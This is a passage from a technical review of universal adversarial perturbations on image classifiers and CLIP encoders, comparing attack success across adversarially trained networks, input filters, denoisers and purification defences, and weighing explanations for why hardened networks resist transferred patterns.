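The ordering changes if we rank the networks by their accuracy under attack. The next table converts the results for the generative attack at ε = 32 into accuracy. The last column divides the loss in accuracy by the clean accuracy.

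| Target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ensemble-trained with three networks | 75.0% | 41.7% | 44% |
| Inception-v3, ensemble-trained with four networks | 75.5% | 46.1% | 39% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble-trained | 78.7% | 56.2% | 29% |
| PGD | 59.1% | 48.9% | 17% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 51.4% | 21.4% | 58% |
| Feature denoising | 64.9% | 53.8% | 17% |

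The ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2 lost more than twice as many points of accuracy as the PGD network but still labelled more images correctly, because it started almost 20 points ahead. At ε = 16, all three ensemble-trained networks remained more accurate than the other three under the generative attack. Someone who expected only weak transferred patterns could reasonably prefer ensemble training. If they also expected stronger attacks, they would need to know how accurate the networks are when the attacker has full access, which a transfer test does not measure.

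Adversarial logit pairing doesn't fit the pattern. Like the PGD network, it was trained against its own perturbations, yet it lost the largest share of its accuracy of all six. It was also the only target on which the 2017 method added more than two points at ε = 16. Training a network against its own perturbations evidently isn't enough to stop transferred patterns, and averaging these three networks and calling the result the effect of full adversarial training would be misleading.

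Architecture may explain some of the difference between the groups. All three ensemble-trained targets belong to the Inception family, as does every source in the comparison, while the feature-denoising network is a ResNeXt-101. Patterns often transfer better between related networks, but using a source with the same architecture as the target brought no advantage here. On the Inception-v3 ensemble-trained with three networks, the 2017 pattern from an ordinary Inception-v3 added 1.00 point at ε = 16, while the patterns from Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2 added 2.08 and 1.88. This makes a large family effect less likely but doesn't exclude it, since no source came from outside the family. A cleaner test would train one architecture with each method and attack all the versions with the same patterns.

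### How much the budget matters

Doubling the perturbation budget from ε = 16 to ε = 32 usually much more than doubled the increase in error. For the generative attack, the increase grew about sixfold on the first ensemble-trained Inception-v3, eightfold on the PGD network and twentyfold on the feature-denoising network. It only about doubled on the logit-pairing network, where it was already large at ε = 16.

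Results at a single budget can therefore be misleading. At ε = 16, the generative attack added 0.56 points on the feature-denoising network and 3.76 on the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2, so both defences look nearly immune. At ε = 32, the increases were 11.1 and 22.5. However, a budget of 32 lets each colour value move by an eighth of the full scale, which makes the pattern much easier to see. In Lee and colleagues' examples, the pattern already leaves more artefacts at ε = 16 than at 8 or 10. The larger budget is relevant for an attacker who needs to fool a machine and doesn't mind if a person notices.

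Whether a result at ε = 32 counts as a failure of the defence depends on the training budget, the largest perturbation the network was trained to resist. If the budget was 16, a test at ε = 16 measures robustness within the intended range, and a test at ε = 32 measures how much robustness remains beyond it. If the budget was 4, both tests are outside the range. Li and colleagues don't give the training budgets of the networks they attacked, so the ranking of the six networks could partly reflect the budget each developer chose, as well as the training method.

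Universal attacks are generally hard to compare with defences built for image-specific attacks because the two use different perturbation budgets. Shafahi and colleagues note that image-specific perturbations with a budget as small as ε = 2 can often do considerable damage to an ordinary ImageNet classifier, whereas earlier universal attacks on ImageNet used ε = 10. Defences against image-specific attacks on ImageNet have therefore concentrated on smaller budgets. Shafahi and colleagues also wrote that no ImageNet network at the time could resist image-specific perturbations at ε = 10. This is consistent with the near-zero increases on the PGD network at ε = 16, because those perturbations were computed on a different network.

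### Universal and image-specific perturbations

Li and colleagues ran three image-specific attacks from the same source, which show how much of the low success is due to universality. The simplest takes one gradient step and moves every colour value by the full budget. Another takes many smaller steps with momentum. The third also resizes and pads the image at random between steps, so the perturbation depends less on exact pixel positions. The table gives the smallest and largest error increase among the three, in percentage points.

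| Target | Image-specific, ε = 16 | Image-specific, ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ensemble-trained with three networks | 10.0 to 16.7 | 17.3 to 26.1 |
| Inception-v3, ensemble-trained with four networks | 9.34 to 16.2 | 15.9 to 25.0 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble-trained | 6.86 to 10.8 | 13.3 to 19.6 |
| PGD | 1.36 to 1.90 | 6.86 to 12.8 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 15.3 to 17.0 | 24.4 to 32.3 |
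| Feature denoising | 1.00 to 1.62 | 7.48 to 13.3 |

At ε = 16, universal patterns were nearly always weaker than image-specific ones. The universal attack was stronger in only two of 36 comparisons, which matched each of two universal attacks with each of three image-specific attacks on six targets. Both exceptions were the generative attack on the logit-pairing network. The difference is large on the ensemble-trained networks, where every image-specific attack added at least 6.86 points and no universal attack added more than 5.48.

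On the PGD and feature-denoising networks, the image-specific attacks hardly worked either, with none adding as much as 2 points at ε = 16. An attacker would have gained very little by computing a new perturbation for every image instead of using one fixed pattern, so the main obstacle in these two cases is the transfer from an undefended source.

At ε = 32, however, the generative attack beat all three image-specific attacks on every ensemble-trained network and two of the three on each of the other targets. Overall it won 15 of 18 comparisons, while the 2017 method lost all 18. This is consistent with the rule that universal risk cannot exceed adversarial risk, because in a transfer test the attacker optimises both kinds of perturbation on the source network, not the target.

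Image-specific attacks also gained more from a better source. When Li and colleagues replaced Inception-v3 with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the source, the attack with random resizing rose from 16.7 to 25.8 points on the first ensemble-trained network at ε = 16, while the 2017 method rose from 1.00 to 1.88. On the PGD network, the same change raised the image-specific result only from 1.84 to 2.36 points, so a better undefended source helped neither type of attack much there.

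### Ensemble-trained networks in 2025

Attacks have improved a good deal since 2019, but the data-free patterns that Lee and colleagues computed on ResNet152 at ε = 10 still had fooling ratios of only 19.8% on an ensemble-trained Inception-v3 and 13.1% on an ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2. On undefended networks, the ratios were 76% to 89% in three cases and 58.8% in a fourth.

Ensemble training appears to cut the attack's success to about a quarter, but architecture may explain part of the difference. None of the four undefended networks shares an architecture with a defended one, and some architectures are harder to fool than others even undefended. Lee and colleagues also tested an undefended Inception-v3, using other sources. The table compares it with the ensemble-trained Inception-v3, again at ε = 10.

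| Source | Inception-v3 target | TRM-UAP | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | undefended | 37.4% | 42.3% |
| DenseNet121 | undefended | 32.1% | 50.7% |
| MobileNet-v3-Large | undefended | 30.1% | 46.3% |
| ResNet152 | ensemble-trained | 17.0% | 19.8% |

In this closer comparison, the fooling ratio on the ensemble-trained network is about 40% to 55% of that on the ordinary one. The defence still has a clear effect, but roughly half of its apparent protection disappears when the two networks share an architecture. The comparison is still approximate because the source networks differ, and a perturbation from ResNet152 might do better or worse on an undefended Inception-v3 than one from ResNet50.

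A fooling ratio of 13.1% is also hard to interpret because Lee and colleagues compare their pattern on the defended networks only with TRM-UAP, not with random noise. Many images lie close to a boundary between two classes, and almost any disturbance can push some of them across. In the 2017 experiments, random noise changed about 10% of labels on an undefended network, though the limit on the noise's size was different. Some of the 13.1%, perhaps much of it, may therefore not be due to the pattern's adversarial design.

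The defence in this test is also old, dating from 2018, and Li and colleagues had already attacked networks of the same two types. The result shows that modern universal patterns still transfer poorly to ensemble-trained networks at ε = 10, but it provides little evidence about networks trained with more recent methods.

### Why the two measures cannot share a column

The 2019 and 2025 results for the ensemble-trained Inception-v3 can't be compared directly, because the 2019 figure of 1.00 is an error increase and the 2025 figure of 19.8 is a fooling ratio. Shafahi and colleagues preferred to report accuracy because a perturbation can raise the fooling ratio by correcting the network's mistakes.

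The two measures can differ by up to twice the clean error rate. The table uses the rates that Li and colleagues measured to show what each published figure implies about the other, unreported measure.

| Published result | Clean error | Possible value of the other measure |
|---|---|---|
| Error increase of 1.00 (2017 method, Inception-v3, ε = 16) | 25.0% | Fooling ratio from 1.0% to 51.0% |
| Error increase of 5.48 (generative, Inception-v3, ε = 16) | 25.0% | Fooling ratio from 5.5% to 55.5% |
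| Fooling ratio of 19.8% (2025, Inception-v3, ε = 10) | 25.0% | Error increase from −19.8 to 19.8 |
| Fooling ratio of 13.1% (2025, Inception-ResNet-v2, ε = 10) | 21.3% | Error increase from −13.1 to 13.1 |

Even without unrealistic extremes, such as an attack that corrects every mistake, the error increase could vary widely. If 2% of images went from wrong to right and 5% from one wrong label to another, a fooling ratio of 19.8% would mean that 12.8% went from right to wrong, and error would rise by 10.8 points. If those shares were 5% and 8%, error would rise by only 1.8 points. The budgets, sources and attacks also differ, so no conversion could isolate the progress between 2019 and 2025.

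Rankings within each study are safer to compare. The ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2 was harder to fool than the Inception-v3 in the 2025 test, and the generative attack gave the same order in 2019 at both budgets. The 2017 method gave this order at ε = 32 but not at ε = 16, where the two networks differed by less than one point.

### Adversarially fine-tuned vision-language encoders

Much current work on universal patterns concerns CLIP, a type of model with an image encoder and a text encoder trained together to produce similar vectors for a photograph and its caption. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's vector with the vectors for the class names and picks the closest. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, use a CLIP image encoder as their visual component.

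The strongest of these attacks for which there is also a test on adversarially trained encoders comes from Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*. With f for an image encoder and sim for the similarity of two vectors, they look for the pattern that moves the encoder's output furthest from its output on the clean image:

$$\min_{\|v\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x+v),\,f(x)\big)\big]$$

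This objective needs no labels, so the attacker can combine encoders with different architectures and training data. Huang and colleagues assembled up to 64 undefended encoders as sources and used a perturbation budget of 12. Using every encoder at each update would be slow, so the attack chooses a few each time. It favours those that the current pattern has fooled least, with a bonus for those it has seldom chosen. It then averages their losses and updates the pattern with a small sign step.

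They tested the patterns on nine undefended encoders that were not among the sources and measured the share of the clean score that the attack removes. For classification, this is the increase in error divided by the clean accuracy, as in the last column of the accuracy table above. Averaged over eight image collections, a pattern from a single source removed 48.4% of the clean accuracy, and one from the pool of 64 removed 75.6%. On ImageNet alone, the figures were 31.2% and 63.4%.

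Huang and colleagues then tested CLIP encoders that developers had adversarially fine-tuned, meaning trained further on perturbed images. Two such encoders, FARE-2 and TeCoA-2, resisted the patterns that had a limit on each colour value, but not two other kinds of universal attack. One limits the pattern's overall Euclidean length, so individual pixels can change more, and the other is a patch that covers part of the image.

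So even a pattern built from dozens of modern encoders fails against adversarially trained ones when its limit is of the same type as in most adversarial training. This agrees with the older results on classifiers. The success of the other two attacks could mean that fine-tuning protects only against the type of perturbation used in training. But these attacks were also stronger on the undefended encoders, where the versions built from 64 sources removed 89.7% of accuracy with the Euclidean limit and 96.0% with the patch, compared with 75.6% for the ordinary pattern. To separate the two explanations, one could weaken the Euclidean pattern and the patch until all three attacks did equal damage to an undefended encoder, and then compare them on the fine-tuned ones.

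A perturbation can transfer poorly to CLIP even when the model has no defence. Huang and colleagues tested perturbations that other researchers had computed on ordinary ImageNet classifiers, and TRM-UAP from ResNet152 removed only 23.6% of the undefended encoders' ImageNet accuracy. Results also vary widely among complete vision-language models without defences. The strongest version of Huang and colleagues' own attack reduced BLIP2's captioning score on MSCOCO photographs by 64.1% and LLaVA-7B's by 29.6%. A test on a model with a hardened encoder would therefore need the same model with its ordinary encoder for comparison.

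### Adversarially trained transformers and current ImageNet models

Comparable tests on current robust classifiers are hard to find. A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no tests of universal patterns on adversarially trained vision transformers, though such tests may exist.

Recent papers tend not to test this. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents the attack that adjusts the source model's weights while it computes the pattern. Zhang and colleagues tested it against JPEG compression and two methods that clean the input, but not against an adversarially trained network. Whether varying the weights of an undefended source helps against adversarially trained targets therefore remains open. They also used transformers as sources, and a pattern from the transformer ViT-B reached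 an average fooling ratio of 54.6% on five undefended convolutional networks. They did not test patterns from convolutional networks on transformers.

The most striking recent success rates also come from attacks on normally trained models. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compute a universal pattern on a single CLIP model that makes other models assign a class of the attacker's choice. The attacker describes the desired class and the alternatives in words, and needs neither the target model nor its training images. The method compares the shift the pattern causes in CLIP's image vector with the shift in the text vector from the original class to the desired one. It also applies random changes in scale, rotation and position so that the pattern doesn't become too specific to CLIP. On ImageNet, the pattern produced the chosen class for up to 85.1% of images.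 Forcing a chosen class is harder than causing just any wrong label, but because the targets were normally trained, this rate can't be assumed to hold for hardened models.

A test on a robust transformer would have to account for the difficulty of transferring perturbations even to undefended transformers. Lee and colleagues reached 13.9% on the undefended transformer DeiT3 with a convolutional source, less than their 19.8% on the ensemble-trained Inception-v3. Huang and colleagues similarly found that patterns from convolutional CLIP encoders transfer poorly to transformer-based ones, while transfer in the other direction works better. A convolutional source could therefore make an adversarially trained transformer look secure even if the training contributed nothing. Using a transformer as the source, and also attacking an undefended copy of the target, would make the effect of the training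 much easier to see.

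## Do they survive input filters and denoisers?

Filters and denoisers often weaken universal perturbations without stopping them. JPEG compression reduced one recent pattern's success on undefended networks by about a fifth. The denoiser in the 2019 comparison almost completely stopped the two existing universal attacks at ε = 16 but not at ε = 32. Defences built for universal patterns restore most of the lost accuracy, though the first such defence did so reliably only for patterns like those in its training data.

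### How each defence acts on a fixed pattern

A filter processes the photograph and the added pattern together, so the same pattern can come out differently on different images. JPEG compression, for example, cuts the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of a fixed step, usually with larger steps for finer waves.

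Suppose JPEG rounds the strength of one wave to the nearest multiple of 20, and the pattern adds 6 to that strength. In a smooth part of the photograph, where the strength is near 0, the 6 rounds back to 0 and the pattern disappears. Where the strength is 47, the clean value rounds to 40 and the perturbed value of 53 rounds to 60, so the change grows from 6 to 20. If the image's own values are spread evenly between the rounding points, 30% of blocks change by 20 and the rest don't change, so the average change is still 6. JPEG therefore erases a faint, fine pattern in smooth areas but lets it through unevenly in textured ones.

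Total variation minimisation looks for an image z that stays close to the input x but has smaller differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\min_z\ \|z-x\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z)$$

TV(z) is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the amount of smoothing. If four grey pixels in a row all have value 100, adding the pattern +10, −10, +10, −10 raises their total variation from 0 to 60, whereas adding +10, +10, −10, −10 raises it only to 20. The filter therefore tends to flatten the first pattern much more than the second, although both use the full budget at every pixel.

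Random resizing and padding slightly changes the size of the image and places it at a random position inside a border. Most of the pattern survives, but its pixels no longer line up with the positions the attacker optimised them for. Universal patterns tolerate small shifts better than image-specific ones, so this filter should be less effective against them.

The high-level representation guided denoiser is a network placed in front of the classifier. As Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019) describe in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, its developers train it to minimise the difference between φ(D(x + r)) and φ(x), where φ is the classifier's higher-layer responses, D is the denoiser, x is the clean image and r is the perturbation. A denoiser trained only to match pixels could leave a faint residue that grows as it passes through the classifier's layers.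 Comparing higher-layer responses penalises that residue directly.

### One pattern with and without JPEG

Lee and colleagues tested JPEG compression against universal perturbations computed on an undefended ResNet152 at ε = 10. The table compares the resulting fooling ratios with those they report elsewhere without compression for the same attacks and source model. TRM-UAP is the earlier data-free attack.

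| Target | Lee and colleagues, no filter | With JPEG | TRM-UAP, no filter | With JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 58.82% | 56.74% | 53.56% | 53.57% |
| VGG16 | 88.59% | 73.62% | 77.20% | 58.38% |
| VGG19 | 87.35% | 69.41% | 73.30% | 53.86% |
| ResNet152 (the source) | 85.65% | 58.61% | 67.46% | 39.94% |
| GoogLeNet | 76.00% | 62.00% | 57.54% | 45.44% |

JPEG compression reduces the average share of labels changed by the newer pattern from 79.3% to 64.1%, but the pattern still changes more than half the labels on every network. Ensemble adversarial training gave far more protection, with patterns from the same attack and source changing under 20% of labels.

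Both patterns lost about 27 points on ResNet152 and almost nothing on AlexNet, so the effect seems to depend more on the target than on the attack. The drop on ResNet152 may be large because the details specific to a pattern's source are fine, and JPEG rounds fine details most coarsely. Alternatively, ResNet152 may rely on fine detail more than the other networks do. Repeating the test with patterns from a different source would distinguish between the two explanations.

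The supplement doesn't specify the JPEG quality setting, and stronger compression would remove more of the pattern. Compression also changes the model's labels for some clean photographs. If the test compared each label with the one for the uncompressed original, JPEG itself caused part of the remaining fooling ratio.

The loss of accuracy on clean images is clearer in the tests by Borkar and colleagues, who used patterns from the 2017 method at ε = 10. They report restoration accuracy, the accuracy on a half-clean, half-perturbed test set divided by the accuracy on clean images. An undefended network that got every perturbed image wrong would still score 50%. JPEG compression raised the score from 69.1% to 83.0% on GoogLeNet, left it at 67.0% on ResNet152 and lowered it from 59.6% to 55.4% on CaffeNet. On CaffeNet, it presumably lowered accuracy on clean images more than it raised accuracy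 on perturbed ones.

Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017) found in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* that compression based on the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG uses, reduces fooling ratios. But they note that a defender who doesn't know whether an image has been perturbed can't easily choose how much to compress it.

### Total variation, resizing and the denoiser

Li and colleagues made universal perturbations on an undefended Inception-v3 and tested them against nine defences, three of which clean the input in some way. The table shows how much the two existing universal attacks raised the error, in percentage points.

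| Target | Clean error | 2017 method, ε = 16 | 2017 method, ε = 32 | Generative, ε = 16 | Generative, ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation minimisation | 37.4% | 4.78 | 12.1 | 18.5 | 50.1 |
| Random resizing and padding | 19.9% | 2.42 | 6.66 | 3.52 | 26.9 |
| High-level denoiser | 18.6% | 1.94 | 11.3 | 1.34 | 37.9 |

Total variation minimisation did worst, with accuracy falling from 62.6% to 12.5% under the generative attack at ε = 32, the lowest of all nine defences. It was also the only one of these three targets for which the 2017 method's results depended much on the source model. At ε = 32, that method increased error by 12.1 points with Inception-v3 as the source and by 24.7 with Inception-ResNet-v2, while the figures for the other two targets changed by less than 2 points.

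At ε = 16, the denoiser had the highest accuracy of the nine under both universal attacks, about 80%. Under the generative attack at ε = 32, it dropped to 43.5% and sixth place. A learned denoiser may remove only perturbations about as strong as those it was trained on, which would explain the abrupt drop.

Against the denoiser and the resizing filter, the generative attack did less damage than any of the three image-specific attacks at ε = 16, but more than any of them at ε = 32. The 2017 method did less damage than any of the three at both values of ε.

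These results don't isolate the filters' effect, because Li and colleagues don't report results for the same classifiers without them. The denoiser and the resizing filter were the top two entries in a 2017 competition, and entrants could put a filter in front of a hardened classifier. All four increases for the resizing entry are within five points of those for the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2, so the filter may have added little.

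The denoiser also looks weaker when the attacker has a copy of the classifier behind it. Borkar and colleagues computed patterns on an ordinary ResNet152 and tested them on a version with the denoiser in front. Restoration accuracy rose only from 67.0% to 73.9% for the 2017 method and from 64.0% to 66.3% for the generative attack. It rose from 67.1% to 93.2% for a stochastic gradient attack, so success against one kind of universal pattern is weak evidence of success against another.

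### A rectifying network trained on stored patterns

Akhtar and colleagues built what they call the first dedicated defence against universal perturbations. A perturbation rectifying network repairs the image before the classifier receives it, and a detector decides whether to use the repaired version. For patterns with a limit on each colour value, they proceeded as follows:

1. They computed 25 patterns for each classifier with the 2017 method at ε = 10. Each pattern changed at least 80% of labels, and no two were very similar. They kept five for testing.
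2. They expanded the other 20 to 250 by taking random steps along the directions of the stored patterns. This is much faster than running the attack again.
3. They added these patterns to about half of 200,000 image crops. They then trained the rectifying network so that the classifier would give each repaired image the label it gave the clean original.
4. They trained the detector on the difference between the rectifying network's input and output, after converting it into waves.

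On new images with the five unused patterns, the detector was right about 98% of the time for all three classifiers. The defence rate (restoration accuracy with the detector in use) was 96.4% on GoogLeNet, 95.2% on CaffeNet and 92.2% on VGG-F. Half the test images were clean, so the rate for perturbed images alone could be lower. If the defence did not change accuracy on clean images, it restored about 93%, 90% and 84% of the original accuracy on perturbed ones.

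The five test patterns were new, but they came from the same attack and the same network as the training patterns. When Akhtar and colleagues used patterns from a different network, the defence rate ranged from 73.8% to 93.5%. It stayed high when the two networks were CaffeNet and VGG-F, which have similar architectures, and was lowest for a defence trained on GoogLeNet patterns and tested on CaffeNet ones.

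Borkar and colleagues later tested the rectifying network on patterns from other attacks. Compared with no defence, it lowered restoration accuracy on CaffeNet from 67.0% to 66.0% for a generator-based attack and from 81.5% to 73.2% for an attack that uses singular vectors. They appear to have used the network without its detector in this test, so some of the drop could come from needless changes to clean images.

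### Repairing features inside the network

Borkar and colleagues moved the repair from the image to the network's internal signals. A convolutional filter, the basic unit of these networks, outputs weighted sums of its inputs. If no input changes by more than ε, then the change e in such a sum satisfies

$$|e|=\Big|\sum_j w_j r_j\Big|\le\sum_j |w_j|\,|r_j|\le \varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|,$$

where w_j are the filter's weights and r_j the changes in its inputs. Filters with large weights can pass on the most disturbance. The formula only gives an upper limit, but the measured disturbance followed the same ranking well.

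To measure how much these filters matter, Borkar and colleagues cancelled the disturbance in the top-ranked half of the first layer's filters. On 1,000 images, CaffeNet's accuracy under attack rose from 10% to 56%, compared with 58% on clean images. A deployed defence doesn't have the clean image, so it can't cancel the disturbance exactly. Borkar and colleagues therefore add small networks, in at most six layers, that learn to estimate the clean signals.

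They trained only these added units, using clean images and images perturbed with 2,000 synthetic patterns. To avoid overfitting, they made the synthetic patterns by mixing 25 stored patterns of the 2017 type. In their 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues note that fine-tuning a classifier on a fixed set of stored patterns had brought only marginal gains, as one would expect if the classifier learns to resist just those patterns.

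The table gives accuracy at ε = 10. The last two columns show, for each classifier, the other network whose pattern left the defended version with the lowest accuracy. That network was VGG-16 for every classifier except VGG-16 itself, for which it was CaffeNet.

| Classifier | Clean | Own pattern, undefended | Own pattern, defended | Other source, undefended | Other source, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
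| CaffeNet | 56.4% | 10.9% | 54.2% | 43.1% | 45.7% |
| VGG-F | 58.4% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 41.7% | 49.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 68.6% | 26.0% | 65.3% | 47.2% | 63.7% |
| VGG-16 | 68.4% | 24.0% | 65.5% | 54.9% | 61.5% |
| ResNet152 | 79.0% | 27.0% | 76.1% | 62.6% | 76.3% |

The defence protected the larger networks against patterns from unseen sources. On CaffeNet, however, it added only 2.6 points against the VGG-16 pattern, and the defended network did worse on that pattern than on CaffeNet's own. A network usually does worse on its own pattern, so this result suggests that the added units had learned CaffeNet's patterns particularly well.

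Feature regeneration also worked better than the rectifying network against perturbations stronger than ε = 10, the strength at which both defences were trained. The next table gives restoration accuracy on CaffeNet.

| Budget | No defence | Rectifying network and detector | Feature regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 10 | 59.6% | 95.2% | 97.6% |
| ε = 15 | 54.3% | 60.4% | 95.2% |
| ε = 20 | 52.5% | 55.5% | 89.6% |
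| ε = 25 | 51.9% | 52.6% | 85.4% |

The rectifying network lost nearly all its benefit when the perturbation budget rose by 50%. Feature regeneration lost effectiveness slowly, and it kept between 84.0% and 97.6% against six universal attacks it was not trained on.

Borkar and colleagues also conclude that their defence beats adversarial training on ResNet152, where restoration accuracy was 98.2% for their defence and 77.8% for adversarial training. But the adversarially trained network scored between 77.5% and 77.8% under five quite different attacks, which suggests that the perturbations hardly affected it. The missing 22% is probably due to adversarial training lowering accuracy on clean images.

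### Attackers who know about the defence

In all these tests, the attacker computed the pattern on the classifier alone, without knowing that anything would repair the image. Mummadi and colleagues raised this as their main objection to detectors and rectifying networks. Akhtar and colleagues concede in a footnote that an attacker who knows the rectifying network could compute a stronger pattern against the network and classifier together. They propose keeping the network secret and add that stronger patterns are easier to detect.

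Borkar and colleagues tested the rectifying network against an attacker with access to its gradients. The 2017 method reached a fooling ratio of 87% on CaffeNet, compared with 90% on the undefended network, so the rectifying network's protection depended almost entirely on secrecy. They don't report whether the detector would have caught these patterns.

The same attack reached at most 42% against feature regeneration, even after 600 passes over the data. But the defence tested had been trained further on patterns computed against the defence itself, so the result doesn't apply to the version trained only on stored patterns. When an attacker couldn't see the defended target and computed patterns on a different network with the same kind of defence, restoration accuracies were 88.9% to 96.3%.

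Some of these tests may have been too weak. On ResNet152 with the high-level denoiser, a gradient attack with full access to the denoiser left accuracy at 68.9%. The generative attack had no access to the denoiser, yet its restoration accuracy of 66.3% implies that the network labelled only about 30% of perturbed images correctly. The gradient attack therefore missed the most damaging perturbation, despite having more information. The same kind of gradient attack left accuracy at 73.1% on ResNet152 with feature regeneration, so that figure could also overstate how well the defence works.

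An attacker can't compute useful gradients through some steps in simple filters, such as JPEG's rounding. A standard workaround, BPDA, runs the real filter forwards but computes the gradient as if the filter had left its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this works relatively well for JPEG and for mean and Gaussian smoothing, because their output stays close to their input.

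### Diffusion purifiers

More recent denoisers use diffusion models, image generators that turn noise into a realistic picture in many small steps. *Fragile by Design* (2025) names DiffPure as the prominent example. DiffPure adds random noise to the input and then uses the generator to remove it, which is meant to remove the perturbation too. The generator learns from ordinary images, so the defender needs no stored perturbation patterns, and the training doesn't favor perturbations made with any particular source network.

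The added noise alone doesn't destroy a universal pattern. Suppose the pattern shifts each of 150,000 values up or down by 10, and the noise has a standard deviation of 40. The noise hides the pattern at any single value, but someone who knew the pattern could still find it easily across the whole image, because its total signal is about 97 times the random variation (10 × √150,000 / 40). The pattern is therefore removed only if the generator leaves it out when rebuilding the image.

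Purifiers seem to remove adversarial perturbations imperfectly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that purification rarely restores the clean image and more often smooths and weakens the perturbation. It also finds BPDA much less effective against diffusion purifiers than against simple filters, because diffusion purifiers change even clean images considerably and the attacker's gradient no longer matches what the purifier does. This shows a weakness in BPDA, and an attacker with a better approximation of the purifier might succeed.

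A universal pattern can survive diffusion purification in at least one task other than classification. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) uses one to protect photographs from unwanted editing by diffusion models. The pattern remained highly effective after diffusion-based purification and did about as well as image-specific protection, or better. However, a pattern that still disrupts an image editor after purification won't necessarily fool a classifier.

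## Why do they lose their effect on adversarially trained networks?

The best-supported explanation is that adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to fine-grained patterns, and universal perturbations computed on undefended networks consist mostly of such patterns. A second explanation treats the perturbation as a strong feature that outweighs the image, and a third treats it as a carrier of weak information about classes. The three overlap, and each has some evidence. Much of that evidence comes from image-specific perturbations or from visual inspection, so the case for universal perturbations rests partly on analogy.

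### A pattern that outweighs the image

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, compare a network's raw scores (logits) for three inputs: the image alone, the pattern alone and the two added together. Each input gives a list of 1,000 scores, one per class. The Pearson correlation between two lists a and c is

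$$r(a,c)=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

The correlation coefficient is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they have no linear relation. The pattern is the dominant input if the scores for the sum of the image and the pattern correlate more strongly with the pattern's scores than with the image's.

To check the correlation measure, Zhang and colleagues added together the two images in each of 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs and ran VGG19 on the sums. In 445 cases the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those cases that photograph was the one with the higher correlation.

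Zhang and colleagues then added a universal pattern aimed at the class "sea lion" to a photograph. The correlation between the network's scores for the photograph and for the sum fell close to 0, and the pattern became the dominant input. Random noise with a standard deviation more than twice the pattern's budget left the photograph's correlation at 0.91. Universal patterns without a target class also dominated, though less strongly. Image-specific perturbations did not, because the network's scores for them alone were only weakly related to its scores for the perturbed image. The researchers conclude that universal perturbations behave like features and the images behave like noise.

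A simplified case shows what would happen if adversarial training removed the response to such a feature. Suppose the scores for the image and the pattern are uncorrelated and add together, with standard deviations s and t. Their sum has a correlation of s/√(s² + t²) with the image score and t/√(s² + t²) with the pattern score. If t is three times s, these correlations are 0.32 and 0.95, and the pattern largely determines the label. If adversarial training cuts t to a tenth of that value while the pattern itself stays the same, the correlations become 0.96 and 0.29, and the image largely determines the label again.

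This explanation is close to circular. If a network keeps the right label under every perturbation within the budget, no fixed pattern within the budget can dominate it. The explanation needs to specify which features lose their influence and why. No published study appears to have tested it directly by repeating the correlation analysis on an adversarially trained network.

### Amplifying the pattern

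Park and colleagues came closest to running such a test. Amplifying the pattern should restore its effect if adversarial training only weakens the network's response to it, but should do nothing if the network no longer uses the feature at all.

One experiment used a universal pattern aimed at the class "bird", computed on an undefended ResNet-18 with a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The pattern's Euclidean length was limited to 6, a typical change of about 4 per colour value on the 0 to 255 scale, and the pattern was then multiplied by a range of factors. As it grew, the undefended network and a second one trained independently classified more images as birds. The adversarially trained network didn't respond to the pattern at any strength tested, or to amplified patches cut from it, including those that most resembled a bird.

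As a control, Park and colleagues computed a pattern of length 30 on the adversarially trained network itself. That network did respond to it, and so did the undefended one, even after they scaled the pattern down.

This supports the idea that the feature has lost its influence, at least for one target class and one architecture. But the test counts only images that the network labels "bird", so it would miss errors into other classes, which may well occur with strong patterns. In the nine-defence comparison by Li and colleagues, the generative attack increased the PGD network's error by 1.28 points, and by 10.2 points when the attack's budget was doubled. A strong pattern can apparently still damage recognition in a fully adversarially trained network, whether or not the network assigns the intended class.

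### Fine and coarse perturbations

Differences in what networks are sensitive to may also explain which patterns stop working. Li and colleagues plotted perturbations computed on ordinary and hardened networks side by side. Those from ordinary networks look like fine, irregular noise, while those from hardened networks are coarser and more structured. Neighbouring pixels in the latter often change in the same direction, which Li and colleagues call regional homogeneity.

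They show it in four settings:

- standard adversarial training, with image-specific perturbations
- adversarial training with feature denoising
- universal adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on universal perturbations
- adversarial training for outlining organs in CT scans

The evidence is a set of example pictures, with no measure of uniformity or count of how often it occurs. Only the third setting involves universal perturbations, and none of the settings involves ensemble adversarial training.

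A related explanation is that defended networks rely on different parts of the image than ordinary networks do. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) mapped the regions that contributed most to the label for three ordinary networks and four defences, including ensemble adversarial training. The maps were similar across the ordinary networks but different for the defences. An attack on an ordinary network might therefore concentrate on regions that matter less to a defended one.

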